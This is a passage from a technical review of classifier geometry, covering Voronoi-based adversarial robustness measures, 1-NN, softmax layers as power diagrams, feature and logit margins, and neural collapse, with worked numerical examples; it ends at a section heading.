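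This has a limited effect because training images of different classes are farther apart. Their smallest distances are 0.737, 0.212, 0.094 and 0.180, all more than 2ε. (For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues first excluded a handful of noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.) No position in a ball is therefore closer to another class, so 1-NN gives the correct label throughout every ball. A network with a standard adversarial accuracy of 100 per cent on the training set must still agree with 1-NN in all the balls. The two measures can differ only when that accuracy is below 100 per cent. For example, a mislabelled position that lies in the balls of five near-duplicates counts as five errors in the standard measure but only one in the Voronoi measure.

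### Whether defences imitate 1-NN

The claim that defences "unknowingly" copy 1-NN is correct inside the balls around training images, and the effect is large. Yang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with l-infinity changes of up to 0.031. Their figures imply that the network with standard training kept the correct label on none of its training images, while the adversarially trained network kept it on 93 per cent. Because 1-NN is correct in all of these balls, the attack found no disagreement between the adversarially trained network and 1-NN in 93 per cent of them. A stronger attack might find disagreement in more of the balls.

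But the network agrees just as much with every other rule that is robust on the training images, so this agreement is no reason to call it an imitation of 1-NN in particular. Suppose the inputs are numbers, with a training point of class A at 0, one of class B at 10, and ε = 1. Any threshold between 1 and 9 gives a perfect score. 1-NN puts the threshold at 5, but the training objective doesn't favour 5 over 2 or 8.

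In high dimensions, the balls also leave most of the relevant space uncovered. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, calculate an upper limit on the share of a class's surroundings that the balls can cover. One of their test cases has two parallel squares, 2 apart, with sides of length 20 and 450 training points in total. Balls of radius 1 can cover at most about 29 per cent of the space within a distance of 1 from the squares in 12 dimensions, and at most 0.7 per cent in 502 dimensions.

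#### New images

For the usual ε, CIFAR-10 test images lie well outside the balls in which training enforces agreement. The ball around a test image can only touch the ball around a training image if the two images are at most 0.062 apart. The smallest measured distance is 0.098 and the average is 0.475, about 15 times ε. The measurement could have missed a close pair if both images received the same random label, which happens with probability 1/10, but the chance of missing all of three separate pairs this way is only 1 in 1,000. The network's behaviour at test images therefore depends on how it extends its labels beyond the balls, which the theorem does not cover.

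Yang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of robustness can move in opposite directions. They added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to the TRADES method. On CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy rose from 48.6 to 52.3 per cent on test images but fell from about 91 to 79 per cent on training images, which means the network agreed less with 1-NN around the training images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such networks are robust because they resemble 1-NN.

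1-NN would in any case be a poor model to copy on CIFAR-10. It mislabelled a quarter of the test images in Hagai and Weiss's two-class CIFAR-10 problems, and the ten-class task is harder. 1-NN labels an image correctly in that task only if the nearest training image from the correct class is closer than any from the nine other classes. At the same error rate per pair of classes, an average of about two of those nine classes would have a closer image. Its ten-class accuracy is therefore at most about 75 per cent and probably far lower. On MNIST digits, however, 1-NN is quite accurate.

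The distances in the table fit this difference. One average comes from a search that leaves out a random tenth of the training images, and the other from a search that leaves out the test image's own class, which is also about a tenth. On MNIST, leaving out the test image's class raises the average distance from 0.904 to 0.990, so the closest images tend to be of the same class. On CIFAR-10 the average barely changes (0.475 against 0.479), so the closest images in l-infinity pixel distance show little tendency to share the test image's class.

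Kim and colleagues concede that the theorem holds only for the data that define the cells, and only if each input has a single possible class. Applying the measure to test images does not remove this limitation, because the test images would then be the sites. The classifier with the perfect score would be a 1-NN rule built from the test images and their labels.

#### What complete agreement would take

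*Random Voronoi Networks* (Verma, Mateo-Bernardó and colleagues, 2026) constructs a three-layer network that reproduces 1-NN everywhere. Each unit in the first layer compares two training images and outputs 1 if the input is at least as close to the first as to the second. The second layer has one unit per training image, which is active if that image wins all its comparisons. The last layer outputs the label of the active unit's image.

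With N training images, the first layer has N(N − 1) units. For CIFAR-10, that is 2.5 billion units, or about 7.7 trillion weights. With far fewer comparisons, the network can't reliably identify the nearest image. If each image is compared with only 99 randomly chosen others instead of all 49,999, an average of 500 images are classed as the nearest. Smaller constructions may exist, but ordinary training seems unlikely to produce anything of this kind.

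The example is also relevant to Kim's further step from labels to features. If we treat the second layer as the feature map, any two training images are √2 apart in feature space. Feature distances between training images therefore contain no information about their pixel distances, even though the network agrees perfectly with 1-NN.

#### What separation does imply

Yang and colleagues instead conclude from their measurements that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust. If any two possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class of the closest possible input stays correct after any change smaller than r. This follows from the earlier sampling condition for 1-NN, with every possible input as a training point. The rule requires all possible images of each class, which nobody has. Replacing them with the training images turns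 the rule into 1-NN and removes the guarantee for new images.

To check that ordinary networks can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained some with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the result had an adversarial accuracy of 99.99 per cent. This shows that suitable weights exist for those images, but not that an algorithm can find them from the training images alone. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate classifier from data. It argues that this does not guarantee that an algorithm can learn a robust one.

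### Estimating the measure on a softmax network

A Voronoi cell in CIFAR-10 has 49,999 potential walls, but most are too far away to matter. By the triangle inequality, a data point more than 2ε from x cannot cut into the ball of radius ε around x. Kim and colleagues use this in the appendix of their preprint, where they keep only the m data points closest to x. If the next closest is more than 2ε away, these m points determine the permitted region exactly.

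For larger ε, they enclose the true region between two simpler ones:

- The outer region contains all positions within ε of x that are closer to x than to any of the m neighbours. It ignores the remaining data points, so the attacker has too much freedom and the resulting accuracy is a lower bound.
- The inner region has the same m walls, but its radius is just under half the distance from x to the next closest data point. The attacker has too little freedom, and the resulting accuracy is an upper bound.

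Even the lower bound is never below standard adversarial accuracy, because the outer region always lies inside the ball.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, an attack limited to Voronoi cells can usually ignore neighbouring training images. The average distance from a training image to its nearest neighbour is about 0.48, so the cell only starts to restrict the attacker at an ε of about 0.24, nearly eight times the usual budget. At the usual budget, the Voronoi and standard measures give the same or almost the same number.

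Kim and colleagues give these formulas without applying them to a network. For a softmax network, the bounds are not enough, because one still has to find the worst position in each region. In l2 the regions are convex, so an attack can change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, use a quadratic program to move the result back to the closest point in the region, and repeat. When the attack finds a position that the network mislabels, a search through all the data can confirm that x is still the nearest point. Each confirmed success lowers the upper bound on the network's score.

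To give a lower bound, a verification method would have to prove that the label is correct throughout the outer region. This becomes harder as ε grows, and the new measure differs from the old one when ε is large. For l-infinity attacks, the cells also need not be convex, so a quadratic program can no longer be used to return to the permitted region.

### Training inside the cells

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell introduced the attacker limited to a Voronoi cell and used it for adversarial training. At each step, they search the cell around a training point instead of a ball of radius ε. They don't have to choose ε in advance, because the cell is small where another class is near and large elsewhere.

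Their version uses no constraints from training points of the same class, because there is no reason to keep the attacker away from them. For each of the other classes, it uses the ten closest training points, which gives 90 constraints in a ten-class problem. For norms other than l2, the attack moves step by step from the training point and stops when the next step would cross the cell's boundary. This shortcut is fast, but it never searches along the boundary, so it can miss the most damaging position in the cell.

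A network's score is its average accuracy over all attack sizes from zero to the largest tested, with 1 as the maximum. On the two parallel squares, Voronoi training scored 0.99 in 12 dimensions and 0.92 in 502, compared with 0.94 and 0.87 for training with balls. The advantage is small given that the balls cover less than one per cent of the space in 502 dimensions, so the network evidently extends its labels far beyond them. Increasing the number of training points from 450 to 6,498 improved ball training only slightly in high dimensions.

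On MNIST with l-infinity attacks, they compared their Voronoi network with a published one trained on balls with ε = 0.3. The two performed almost equally at attack sizes up to 0.3. At 0.4, the Voronoi network classified 76.3 per cent of the digits correctly, and the published network 2.6 per cent. Their overall scores were 0.81 and 0.67. Much of this difference comes from the published network's smaller training radius, since a network trained on balls with ε = 0.4 scored 0.76. However, that network did worse than both others at attack sizes up to 0.3.

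On CIFAR-10 both methods scored 0.29, but the Voronoi network was better against large changes and worse on clean images. An average CIFAR-10 training image is 0.479 from the closest one of another class, so its cell allows changes of about 0.24 in every direction. Voronoi training therefore requires robustness to changes far larger than the usual 0.031, which appears to lower clean accuracy. On MNIST an average cell allows changes of about 0.5, not much more than the 0.3 that ball training already handles.

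Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested with only two gradient attacks, one single-step and one multi-step, so all of these accuracies are upper bounds.

### Regions that adapt to the distribution

Cells around training points depend on which examples are in the training set. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) defines similar regions for the underlying distribution. Its ideal classifier gives each input that can occur its more probable label, and gives any other input the label of the closest input that can occur. The robust region of an input x contains all inputs that are closer to x than to any possible input that has the opposite label or whose two labels are equally probable.

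They prove that this classifier is as accurate as the Bayes classifier even when an attacker can move each input anywhere within its robust region. No classifier with the same accuracy can be robust on strictly larger regions around every input, though one may be robust on larger regions around some inputs. Unlike robustness on balls with a large fixed radius, robustness on these regions does not reduce accuracy.

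For k-NN to approach this ideal on every distribution, k must grow faster than log n, where n is the number of training points, but more slowly than n. As with fixed k, more data creates more places where the neighbours may have the wrong majority. The threshold is logarithmic because the chance of this at any one place shrinks exponentially with k. This chance shrinks most slowly near inputs where the two labels are almost equally likely, and there a k of order log n is too small. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that this growth rate fails when inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an input x has the positive label with probability x.

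This requirement is much weaker than the k of order √(d n log n) in the result of Wang and colleagues, but it applies only in the limit of unlimited data and gives no rate. It still rules out 1-NN when labels are uncertain. 1-NN applies each mistaken training label to that point's whole Voronoi cell, yet its Voronoi-epsilon accuracy on the training set is 100 per cent.

A small experiment by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri illustrates that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness in these regions. They used points on overlapping circles with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, so no classifier can exceed 80 per cent accuracy. They tested kernel classifiers, in which all training points vote with weights that fall with distance. With exponentially falling weights, accuracy under attack approached 80 per cent as the training set grew, even when the attacker could use a substantial part of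 each robust region. With weights that fall more slowly, clean accuracy also levelled off, but accuracy under attack did not, and it was worse for larger regions. Each figure comes from only three runs with 20 test points.

The robust regions could be computed in this experiment because the distribution was known. For photographs, nobody knows which inputs can occur. Substituting the training images turns the regions into the Voronoi cells that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used for training.

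## How a softmax layer divides feature space

A 1-NN classifier derives its regions from given sites, whereas a softmax layer derives them from the weight vectors w_k and the numbers b_k, called *biases*. One can then look for sites that reproduce the softmax regions, and there are many ways to choose them.

Classes i and j tie where (w_i − w_j)·z + b_i − b_j = 0, which is a flat boundary perpendicular to w_i − w_j. The biases only shift this boundary. The region of class i consists of the points on class i's side of its boundaries with all the other classes. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) proves that such a region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Scores change linearly along a segment, so a class that has the highest score at both ends also has the highest score in between. A 1-NN class region, by contrast,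 can consist of many separate pieces.

In two dimensions, the regions of three classes can meet at a central point like the parts of a peace sign, and four regions can be arranged like the panes of a window, where some pairs of classes share no border (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, a 2025 textbook).

### From scores to sites

In a power diagram, each site c_k has an added weight a_k, a single number distinct from the weight vector w_k. A point z belongs to the site with the smallest value of |z − c_k|² − a_k. Raising a_k enlarges the cell of site k. If all the added weights are equal, they cancel out and the result is an ordinary Voronoi diagram.

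To turn a softmax layer into a power diagram, choose any number s above 0 and any vector v, and set

c_k = s·w_k + v

a_k = |s·w_k + v|² + 2s·b_k

Multiplying out the squared distance gives

|z − c_k|² − a_k = |z|² − 2z·v − 2s(w_k·z + b_k)

The first two terms on the right are the same for every class, so the left side is smallest for the class with the highest score. The cells of the power diagram are therefore exactly the softmax regions.

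The freedom in s and v corresponds to two changes to the layer that don't affect its labels. Adding the same vector to every w_k changes all the scores at z by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same too. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number preserves their order. Neither change moves a wall, so the walls cannot determine a unique set of sites.

This also explains why published formulas differ. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) uses s = 1 and v = 0, which gives sites w_k and added weights |w_k|² + 2b_k. *Few-Shot Learning as Cluster-Induced Voronoi Diagrams* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses s = 1/2 and v = 0, which gives sites w_k/2 and added weights |w_k|²/4 + b_k. Both describe the same regions. Some added weights may be negative, but as Balestriero and colleagues point out, adding the same number to all of them doesn't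 change the diagram.

The biases affect only the added weights, so they change the sizes of the cells but not the directions of the walls. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) uses this. It takes the weight vectors of a language model's most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), scatters random vectors over a sphere, and assigns each random vector to the token with the highest score. It then adjusts one offset per token until the share of random vectors in each cell matches the token's probability.

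### When the regions form an ordinary Voronoi diagram

Ma and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition. If

b_k = −|w_k|²/4 for every class

then all their added weights are zero, and the softmax regions are the Voronoi cells of the sites w_k/2. They study few-shot learning, in which a classifier has to learn new classes from a handful of examples each. They impose the condition during training so that they can combine these sites with the average features of the classes in one classifier.

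The condition is far from necessary. One can add the same vector to all the weight vectors, which changes their lengths but not a single output probability, and a layer that met the condition before will usually fail it afterwards. A better test is whether any choice of s and v makes the added weights equal. Subtracting the requirement for class 1 from the requirement for class k leaves

(w_k − w_1)·v = b_1 − b_k + (s/2)(|w_1|² − |w_k|²)

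With K classes and d feature dimensions, this is a system of K − 1 linear equations for the d coordinates of v. It has a solution for every s and every set of biases if the weight vectors are *affinely independent*, meaning the differences w_2 − w_1, w_3 − w_1 and so on are linearly independent. Three points are affinely independent if they do not lie on one line, and four if they do not lie in one plane. Affine independence requires K to be at most d + 1.

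Image classifiers usually have far more features than this requires. With ten classes and the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, there are nine equations in 2,048 unknowns, so each s allows a 2,039-dimensional family of solutions unless the weight vectors happen to be dependent. The regions of such a classifier therefore form an ordinary Voronoi diagram even if it is untrained or very inaccurate. In the five-class tasks of Ma and colleagues, the constraint on the biases puts the sites at w_k/2, but the regions would almost certainly have been Voronoi cells without it.

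Finding that the class means (the average feature vectors of the classes) can serve as the sites would be much more informative. Softmax would then give the same labels as the nearest-class-mean rule. A Voronoi wall lies on the perpendicular bisector of two sites, so for two classes that share a wall, the difference between their means would have to be parallel to w_i − w_j, and their scores would have to be equal at the midpoint between the means. The algebra does not guarantee this, but neural collapse can produce it.

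### An example with three classes

Suppose a softmax layer has two features, three classes with weight vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1), and zero biases. Its three decision boundaries are rays that meet at the origin. Let the feature vector be z = (1, 0.6).

With s = 1, the two equations for v have one solution, (−0.25, −0.25). All three sites then lie at the same distance from the origin, about 1.768, so the added weights are equal.

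| Class | Weight vector | Score at z | Site | Distance from z to site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2.0 | (1.75, −0.25) | 1.134 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 1.2 | (−0.25, 1.75) | 1.699 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −1.6 | (−1.25, −1.25) | 2.913 |

The highest score and the closest site both give class 1. Halving all the sites would give the same regions, because it corresponds to s = 1/2.

Suppose that the mean of class 1 is (1.2, 0.1), the mean of class 2 is (0.7, 0.9), and the mean of class 3 is far away. Softmax labels both of the first two means correctly. But z is 0.539 from the first and 0.424 from the second, so the nearest-class-mean rule assigns z to class 2, while softmax assigns it to class 1. The means differ by (0.5, −0.8), which is not parallel to w_1 − w_2 = (2, −2), so the two rules' boundaries between these classes are not parallel either. Softmax is a nearest-site rule in this example,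 but the class means cannot serve as its sites.

Using the weight vectors themselves as Voronoi sites also gives the wrong regions. At (0.2, −0.1) the scores are 0.4, −0.2 and −0.1, so softmax picks class 1. The closest weight vector, however, is that of class 3, because it is shorter than the other two. With zero biases, softmax and the nearest-weight rule are certain to agree only if all the weight vectors have the same length.

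### More classes than dimensions

A language model ends in a softmax layer with one class for every token in its vocabulary. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, report that translation models typically have about 30,000 tokens and 1,024 features. At that size, making the added weights equal means satisfying 29,999 equations with only 1,025 unknowns, even counting s. In general no solution exists, so the regions form a power diagram but not a Voronoi diagram.

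A softmax class can have no region at all. For example, a fourth class with weight vector (0, 0) and zero bias would always score 0. It would win only where the other three scores, 2z_1, 2z_2 and −z_1 − z_2, were all negative. But if the first two are negative, the third is positive, so the fourth class can never win. This cannot happen in an ordinary Voronoi diagram with distinct sites, because every cell contains at least its own site.

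More generally, a class without a bias advantage has an empty region if its weight vector lies inside the *convex hull* of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Its score is then a weighted average of other classes' scores and cannot exceed the highest of them. A bias can give such a class a region. With a bias of 1, the fourth class wins in a triangle around the origin, where z_1 and z_2 are both below 0.5 and their sum is above −1. The four regions again form a Voronoi diagram, with s = 2/3, because s provides the extra unknown needed for d + 2 classes. But this works only if the required s is positive, and it doesn't help with a vocabulary of thousands.

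Grivas and colleagues searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for tokens with empty regions. For each token, they first ran a quick search that starts at the token's weight vector and repeatedly reflects the point across the boundary between that token and the highest-scoring class. If the token did not score highest within a set number of steps, they used a linear program to either find a point where it does or prove that none exists. They found empty regions in 13 of the translation models and none of the language models. The affected tokens were mostly rare and noisy.

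Empty regions are therefore a minor problem in practice. The other models' regions still need not form Voronoi diagrams, because a power diagram with no empty cells can easily fail to satisfy the equations for v.

#### Claims that language models form Voronoi diagrams

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, plotted a flat slice through the final feature space of Qwen-2, a language model with half a billion parameters. The slice passes through the feature vectors of three prompts and is coloured by the most likely next token at each position. "The quick brown fox" lies in the region for "jumps" and "https://" in the region for "www". The patches look much like Voronoi cells, but a slice through any power diagram also has convex patches with straight sides, so the picture doesn't show whether the regions are Voronoi cells.

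Every power diagram is a slice through an ordinary Voronoi diagram in one more dimension. Balestriero and colleagues illustrate this by lifting the sites out of the original space. If C is at least as large as every added weight a_k, site k can be placed at height √(C − a_k) while the features stay at height zero. The squared distance from z to the lifted site is then |z − c_k|² − a_k + C, so the closest lifted site belongs to the class with the highest score. A language model's softmax layer therefore picks the nearest lifted site, but the features always lie in the slice. A token whose region is empty still has a cell in the larger space, but that cell does not intersect the slice.

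One can also draw a Voronoi diagram in the space of output probabilities. Hajij and Istvan (2020), in *A Topological Framework for Deep Learning*, treat the probabilities as a point in a simplex (a triangle for three classes) whose corners each put probability 1 on one class. The closest corner always belongs to the most probable class, because the squared distances to the corners differ only in the term −2p_k for corner k. This holds for any number of classes and any weights. But it describes only how to choose a label from the probabilities, and its distances are between probability vectors, not feature vectors.

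*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a token's region as the set of feature vectors closest to that token's embedding, but measures a vector's distance from the boundary by the difference between its two highest scores. These two rules can disagree even if the embeddings are the weight vectors of the softmax layer, as they do at (0.2, −0.1) in the three-class example. A vector can lie exactly on the boundary between two nearest-embedding regions and still have a clear gap between its two highest scores.

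### The distance to the nearest boundary

Let softmax assign z to class i. To reach a tie with class j, a change δ to the feature vector has to satisfy

(w_i − w_j)·δ = −(score_i − score_j)

The shortest such change points straight at the wall, against the direction of w_i − w_j, and its length is the lead in score divided by |w_i − w_j|. The feature margin is the smallest of these lengths:

feature margin = min over j ≠ i of (score_i − score_j) / |w_i − w_j|

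In the example, the distance from z to the wall with class 2 is 0.8/2.828 = 0.283, and the distance to the wall with class 3 is 3.6/3.162 = 1.138. The feature margin is the smaller of these, 0.283. With the sites for classes 1 and 2 as the two training points, the bisector formula for 1-NN also gives (1.699² − 1.134²)/(2 × 2.828) = 0.283.

For softmax this minimum is the exact distance, while for 1-NN the distances to single bisectors gave only a bound. Softmax has one site per class, so z leaves the region of class i as soon as it crosses any wall. The closest wall is always part of the region's border, because no other class can score higher than class i before z reaches it. It is therefore enough to compute K − 1 distances, one for each other class, instead of solving the quadratic programs.

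*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) also gives the formula for other norms. For the l-infinity norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of w_i − w_j. In the example this gives 0.8/4 = 0.2, and moving both features by 0.2, to (0.8, 0.8), produces a tie.

#### The logit margin as a substitute

The logit margin is the difference between the two highest scores, without the division by |w_i − w_j|. If every pair of weight vectors is the same distance C apart, the feature margin is the logit margin divided by C.

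Otherwise the two margins can rank inputs differently. In the example, the weight vectors of classes 1 and 2 are 2.828 apart, and each is 3.162 from that of class 3. The vector (0.5, −0.65) has scores of 1, −1.3 and 0.15. Its logit margin of 0.85 is larger than the 0.8 at z, but its feature margin of 0.269 is smaller than the 0.283 at z. With more uneven weight vectors, the closest wall may not belong to the class with the second-highest score.

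The substitution seems harmless for image classifiers. Ngnawé and colleagues tested both margins as predictors of the input margin on 26 adversarially trained networks. The choice of margin changed the rank correlation by at most 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

There is less reason to expect the logit margin to be proportional to distance from the boundary in language models. At most d + 1 points can be equally far apart in d dimensions, so a vocabulary much larger than the number of features rules out exact proportionality. *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026) nevertheless calls a language model's logit margin the "Voronoi margin". Like distance, the logit margin is zero exactly on the boundaries, but elsewhere the feature vectors with the smallest margins may not be the closest to a boundary.

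### What rescaling changes

Multiplying all the weight vectors and biases by 5 leaves every decision boundary of the softmax layer in place. At z in the example, the scores rise from 2, 1.2 and −1.6 to 10, 6 and −8, and the probability of class 1 rises from 0.68 to 0.98. The logit margin rises from 0.8 to 4, but the feature margin stays at 0.283 because the distance between the weight vectors also grows by a factor of 5. A feature vector classified with high confidence can therefore still be close to a boundary, and a fixed threshold for the logit margin can correspond to different distances from the boundary in different networks.

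The feature margin also depends on the scale of the features. If all the features are multiplied by 5 and the weight vectors are divided by 5, the network gives the same scores for every input. Its input margins do not change, but its feature margins become five times as large. Comparing raw feature margins between two networks is therefore meaningless without a common scale for the features.

### Power diagrams in the earlier layers

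Balestriero and colleagues extend the construction to the layers before softmax, as long as these are piecewise affine, as ReLU layers are. A ReLU unit outputs the larger of zero and w·x + b. Taking the larger value for every unit is equivalent to choosing the set of units whose values of w·x + b have the largest sum, so each set can be treated as a class with that sum as its score. With s = 1 and v = 0, the set's site is the sum of its units' weight vectors, and its added weight is the squared length of that vector plus twice the sum of the units' biases. A layer of D units has up to 2^D cells, although many may be empty.

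Within one cell of the first layer, the same units are active everywhere, so the layer's output depends on the input through a single linear map plus a constant. Seen from the input, the second layer's walls are therefore flat inside that cell, and they divide it into a smaller power diagram. The next cell has a different linear map, so the walls change direction when they cross into it. Each further layer divides the existing cells in the same way, and softmax makes the last division. (For deeper layers, the paper prints the added weights with the opposite sign, which is correct only if one adds them to the squared distance instead of subtracting them.)

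Each final cell is convex and has one label. A class's region in input space is a union of many such cells, so it need not be convex or even connected, unlike the regions in feature space. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) cites a 1989 result that two layers are enough to produce a disconnected region.

In experiments with standard networks, Balestriero and colleagues never found more than one image in a cell at any point in training. 1-NN also has one training image per cell, but the sites of the network's cells come from its weights rather than from the images. In deeper layers, a site can lie well outside its own cell. Neighbouring cells can have the same label, so the distance from an image to the edge of its cell is only a lower bound on the input margin.

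## When softmax, class means and nearest neighbours give the same label

With few classes and many features, a softmax layer is almost always a nearest-site rule, but its sites may be unrelated to the training data. Training can move the sites to the class means. It can also pull the training features of each class so close together that the distance to their mean is almost the same as the distance to the nearest of them.

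### The four parts of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described this process in image classifiers that they kept training after the networks could label almost every training image correctly. They call this late stage the terminal phase.

Let μ_k be the mean feature vector of class k, μ_G the average of all K class means, and m_k = μ_k − μ_G the centred mean. Neural collapse has four parts, known as NC1 to NC4.

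- **NC1:** the features of each class shrink onto their mean. If Σ_W is the average of (z − μ_k)(z − μ_k)ᵀ over all training features, then Σ_W → 0.
- **NC2:** the centred means become equally long and equally spaced. For every pair of classes, |m_j| − |m_k| → 0 and the cosine of the angle between m_j and m_k tends to −1/(K − 1).
- **NC3:** the softmax weights line up with the centred means. If W and M are the matrices that contain all the w_k and all the m_k, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, then W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0.
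- **NC4:** the softmax label of z becomes the class with the smallest |z − μ_k|.

The arrangement in NC2 is a *simplex equiangular tight frame*. For three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle centred on the global mean, and the angle between any two of them, measured from the global mean, is 120 degrees. For ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees. No set of K vectors can have a larger angle between every pair. The arrangement needs at least K − 1 feature dimensions.

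### Why aligned weights give the nearest class mean

Suppose that w_k = α·m_k for some positive α, and that the biases are b_k = β − α·m_k·μ_G for some constant β. The score of class k is then

w_k·z + b_k = α·m_k·(z − μ_G) + β

and the squared distance from z to the class mean is

|z − μ_k|² = |z − μ_G|² − 2·m_k·(z − μ_G) + |m_k|²

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and so is the last, by NC2. The class with the highest score therefore always has the closest mean.

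This calculation uses the equal lengths in NC2 but not the equal angles. It doesn't use NC1, so the two rules agree at every feature vector, however far it is from the means. But it needs the right biases, which NC1 to NC3 don't specify. Papyan and colleagues take the biases from a 1990 result by Webb and Lowe about the best last layer for fixed features under squared-error loss. If the features also satisfy NC1 and NC2, that layer has aligned weights and these biases. Papyan and colleagues' corresponding proof for cross-entropy, the usual loss for softmax, uses a layer without biases and works with centred means.

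With the wrong biases, softmax and the nearest-class-mean rule can disagree even when NC1, NC2 and NC3 hold perfectly. Suppose three classes have means (1.4, 0), (−0.1, 0.866) and (−0.1, −0.866), and every training feature is exactly on its class mean. The global mean is (0.4, 0), and the centred means (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866) form an equilateral triangle. If the weights equal the centred means, all three conditions hold. With zero biases, the feature vector (0.2, 0.1) has scores of 0.20, −0.01 and −0.19, so softmax picks class 1. Its distances to the class means are 1.20, 0.82 and 1.01, so the nearest-class-mean rule picks class 2. Biases of −0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 would make the two rules agree everywhere.

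The problem disappears if the global mean is at the origin, and in some other cases too. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, study the *unconstrained features model*, a simplified problem where the training features are free variables instead of outputs of a network. They use squared-error loss, equal class sizes and targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. As the penalty on the biases increases, the best class means change from a simplex into a set of perpendicular vectors. Throughout the change, the uncentred means have equal lengths, the weights are proportional to them and the biases are equal, so softmax and the nearest-class-mean rule agree wherever the global mean is.

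### The original measurements

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven data sets, from MNIST to ImageNet, with the same number of images in every class and no data augmentation. They trained for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the others. They varied the learning rate, training 480 networks in total, and kept the one with the lowest final test error for each combination of network type and data set.

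The check of NC4 counted the test images for which softmax and the nearest class mean gave different labels, with the class means computed from the training images. The share of these images tended to zero over the course of training.

The rules can agree on a wrong label. The final ImageNet networks labelled only 50 to 64 per cent of the test images correctly, so if they nearly always agree with the nearest-class-mean rule, that rule must make most of the same errors. Test accuracy usually rose during the terminal phase, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points, but it fell in 3 of the 21 combinations, including DenseNet on ImageNet, where it went from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent.

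### Whether training has to end in collapse

Most early proofs that collapse is optimal concern the unconstrained features model, which ignores the network below the last layer. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) largely remove this limitation in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They prove that as ResNets and transformers get deeper, their best possible solutions approach those of the unconstrained features model, which are perfectly collapsed. The result holds for cross-entropy and squared-error loss, assuming that classes are of equal size, large weights are penalized, and identical inputs have the same label. For networks with two linear layers per block, the penalty must also shrink towards zero.

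These networks use LayerNorm, which gives every feature vector the same length. In the limit, each training feature also points in the direction of its class's weight vector. The class means are then equally long and proportional to the weights, so softmax with equal biases picks the nearest class mean. However, the theorem is about the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach.

Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, argue that ordinary training usually stops short of neural collapse, mainly because nothing fixes the scale of the features and weights. Doubling all the features and halving all the weights leaves the scores unchanged but reduces the penalty on the weights. Once the network labels every training image correctly, making all the scores larger lowers the loss further without improving any of the angles. The biases add further freedom.

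To fix this, they rescale every feature vector and weight vector to length 1 and drop the biases, so that scores depend only on angles. They also propose two new losses. One compares each class's weight vector with all the images in a training batch, whereas ordinary cross-entropy compares each image with the K weight vectors. On four benchmarks, including ImageNet, the networks came within about 5 per cent of perfect collapse and were more accurate than networks trained with cross-entropy.

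Koromilas and colleagues use "NC4" to mean equal biases, so this figure does not measure agreement with the nearest-class-mean rule. With weight vectors of length 1 and no biases, softmax always gives the label of the nearest weight vector, even in an untrained network. It gives the label of the nearest class mean only if training has also aligned the weights with the means.

Incomplete collapse is compatible with the nearly complete agreement that Papyan and colleagues found, since two rules can give the same labels to almost all images before the angles and lengths are exactly right. Inferring agreement from a measure of collapse is riskier, so one has to count how often the labels match. Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, points out that a low ratio of within-class to between-class scatter, a common summary of collapse, does not establish that the weights are aligned or that the labels agree.

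### Three rules that are easy to confuse

People say that a network "behaves like nearest neighbours" when they mean any of these rules:

- **Nearest class mean in feature space.** The sites are K averages, one per class.
- **Nearest training point in feature space.** The sites are the feature vectors of all the training inputs.
- **Nearest training point in input space.** This is 1-NN on pixels, the rule with exact input margins.

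When NC1 holds exactly, all training features of a class coincide with the class mean, so the nearest training feature and the nearest mean always belong to the same class. Before the collapse is complete, 1-NN and the nearest-class-mean rule can differ. Suppose a single feature places class A at 0 and 4 and class B at 9 and 11. The means are 2 and 10, so the nearest-class-mean rule changes its label at 6. The closest training points of different classes are 4 and 9, so 1-NN changes its label at 6.5. A softmax layer that classifies all four points correctly could change its label anywhere between 4 and 9.

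Collapse doesn't provide a similar link to the rule in input space, because all dog pictures can have nearly the same feature vector even when they are far apart in pixel space.

#### Agreement with nearest neighbours in feature space

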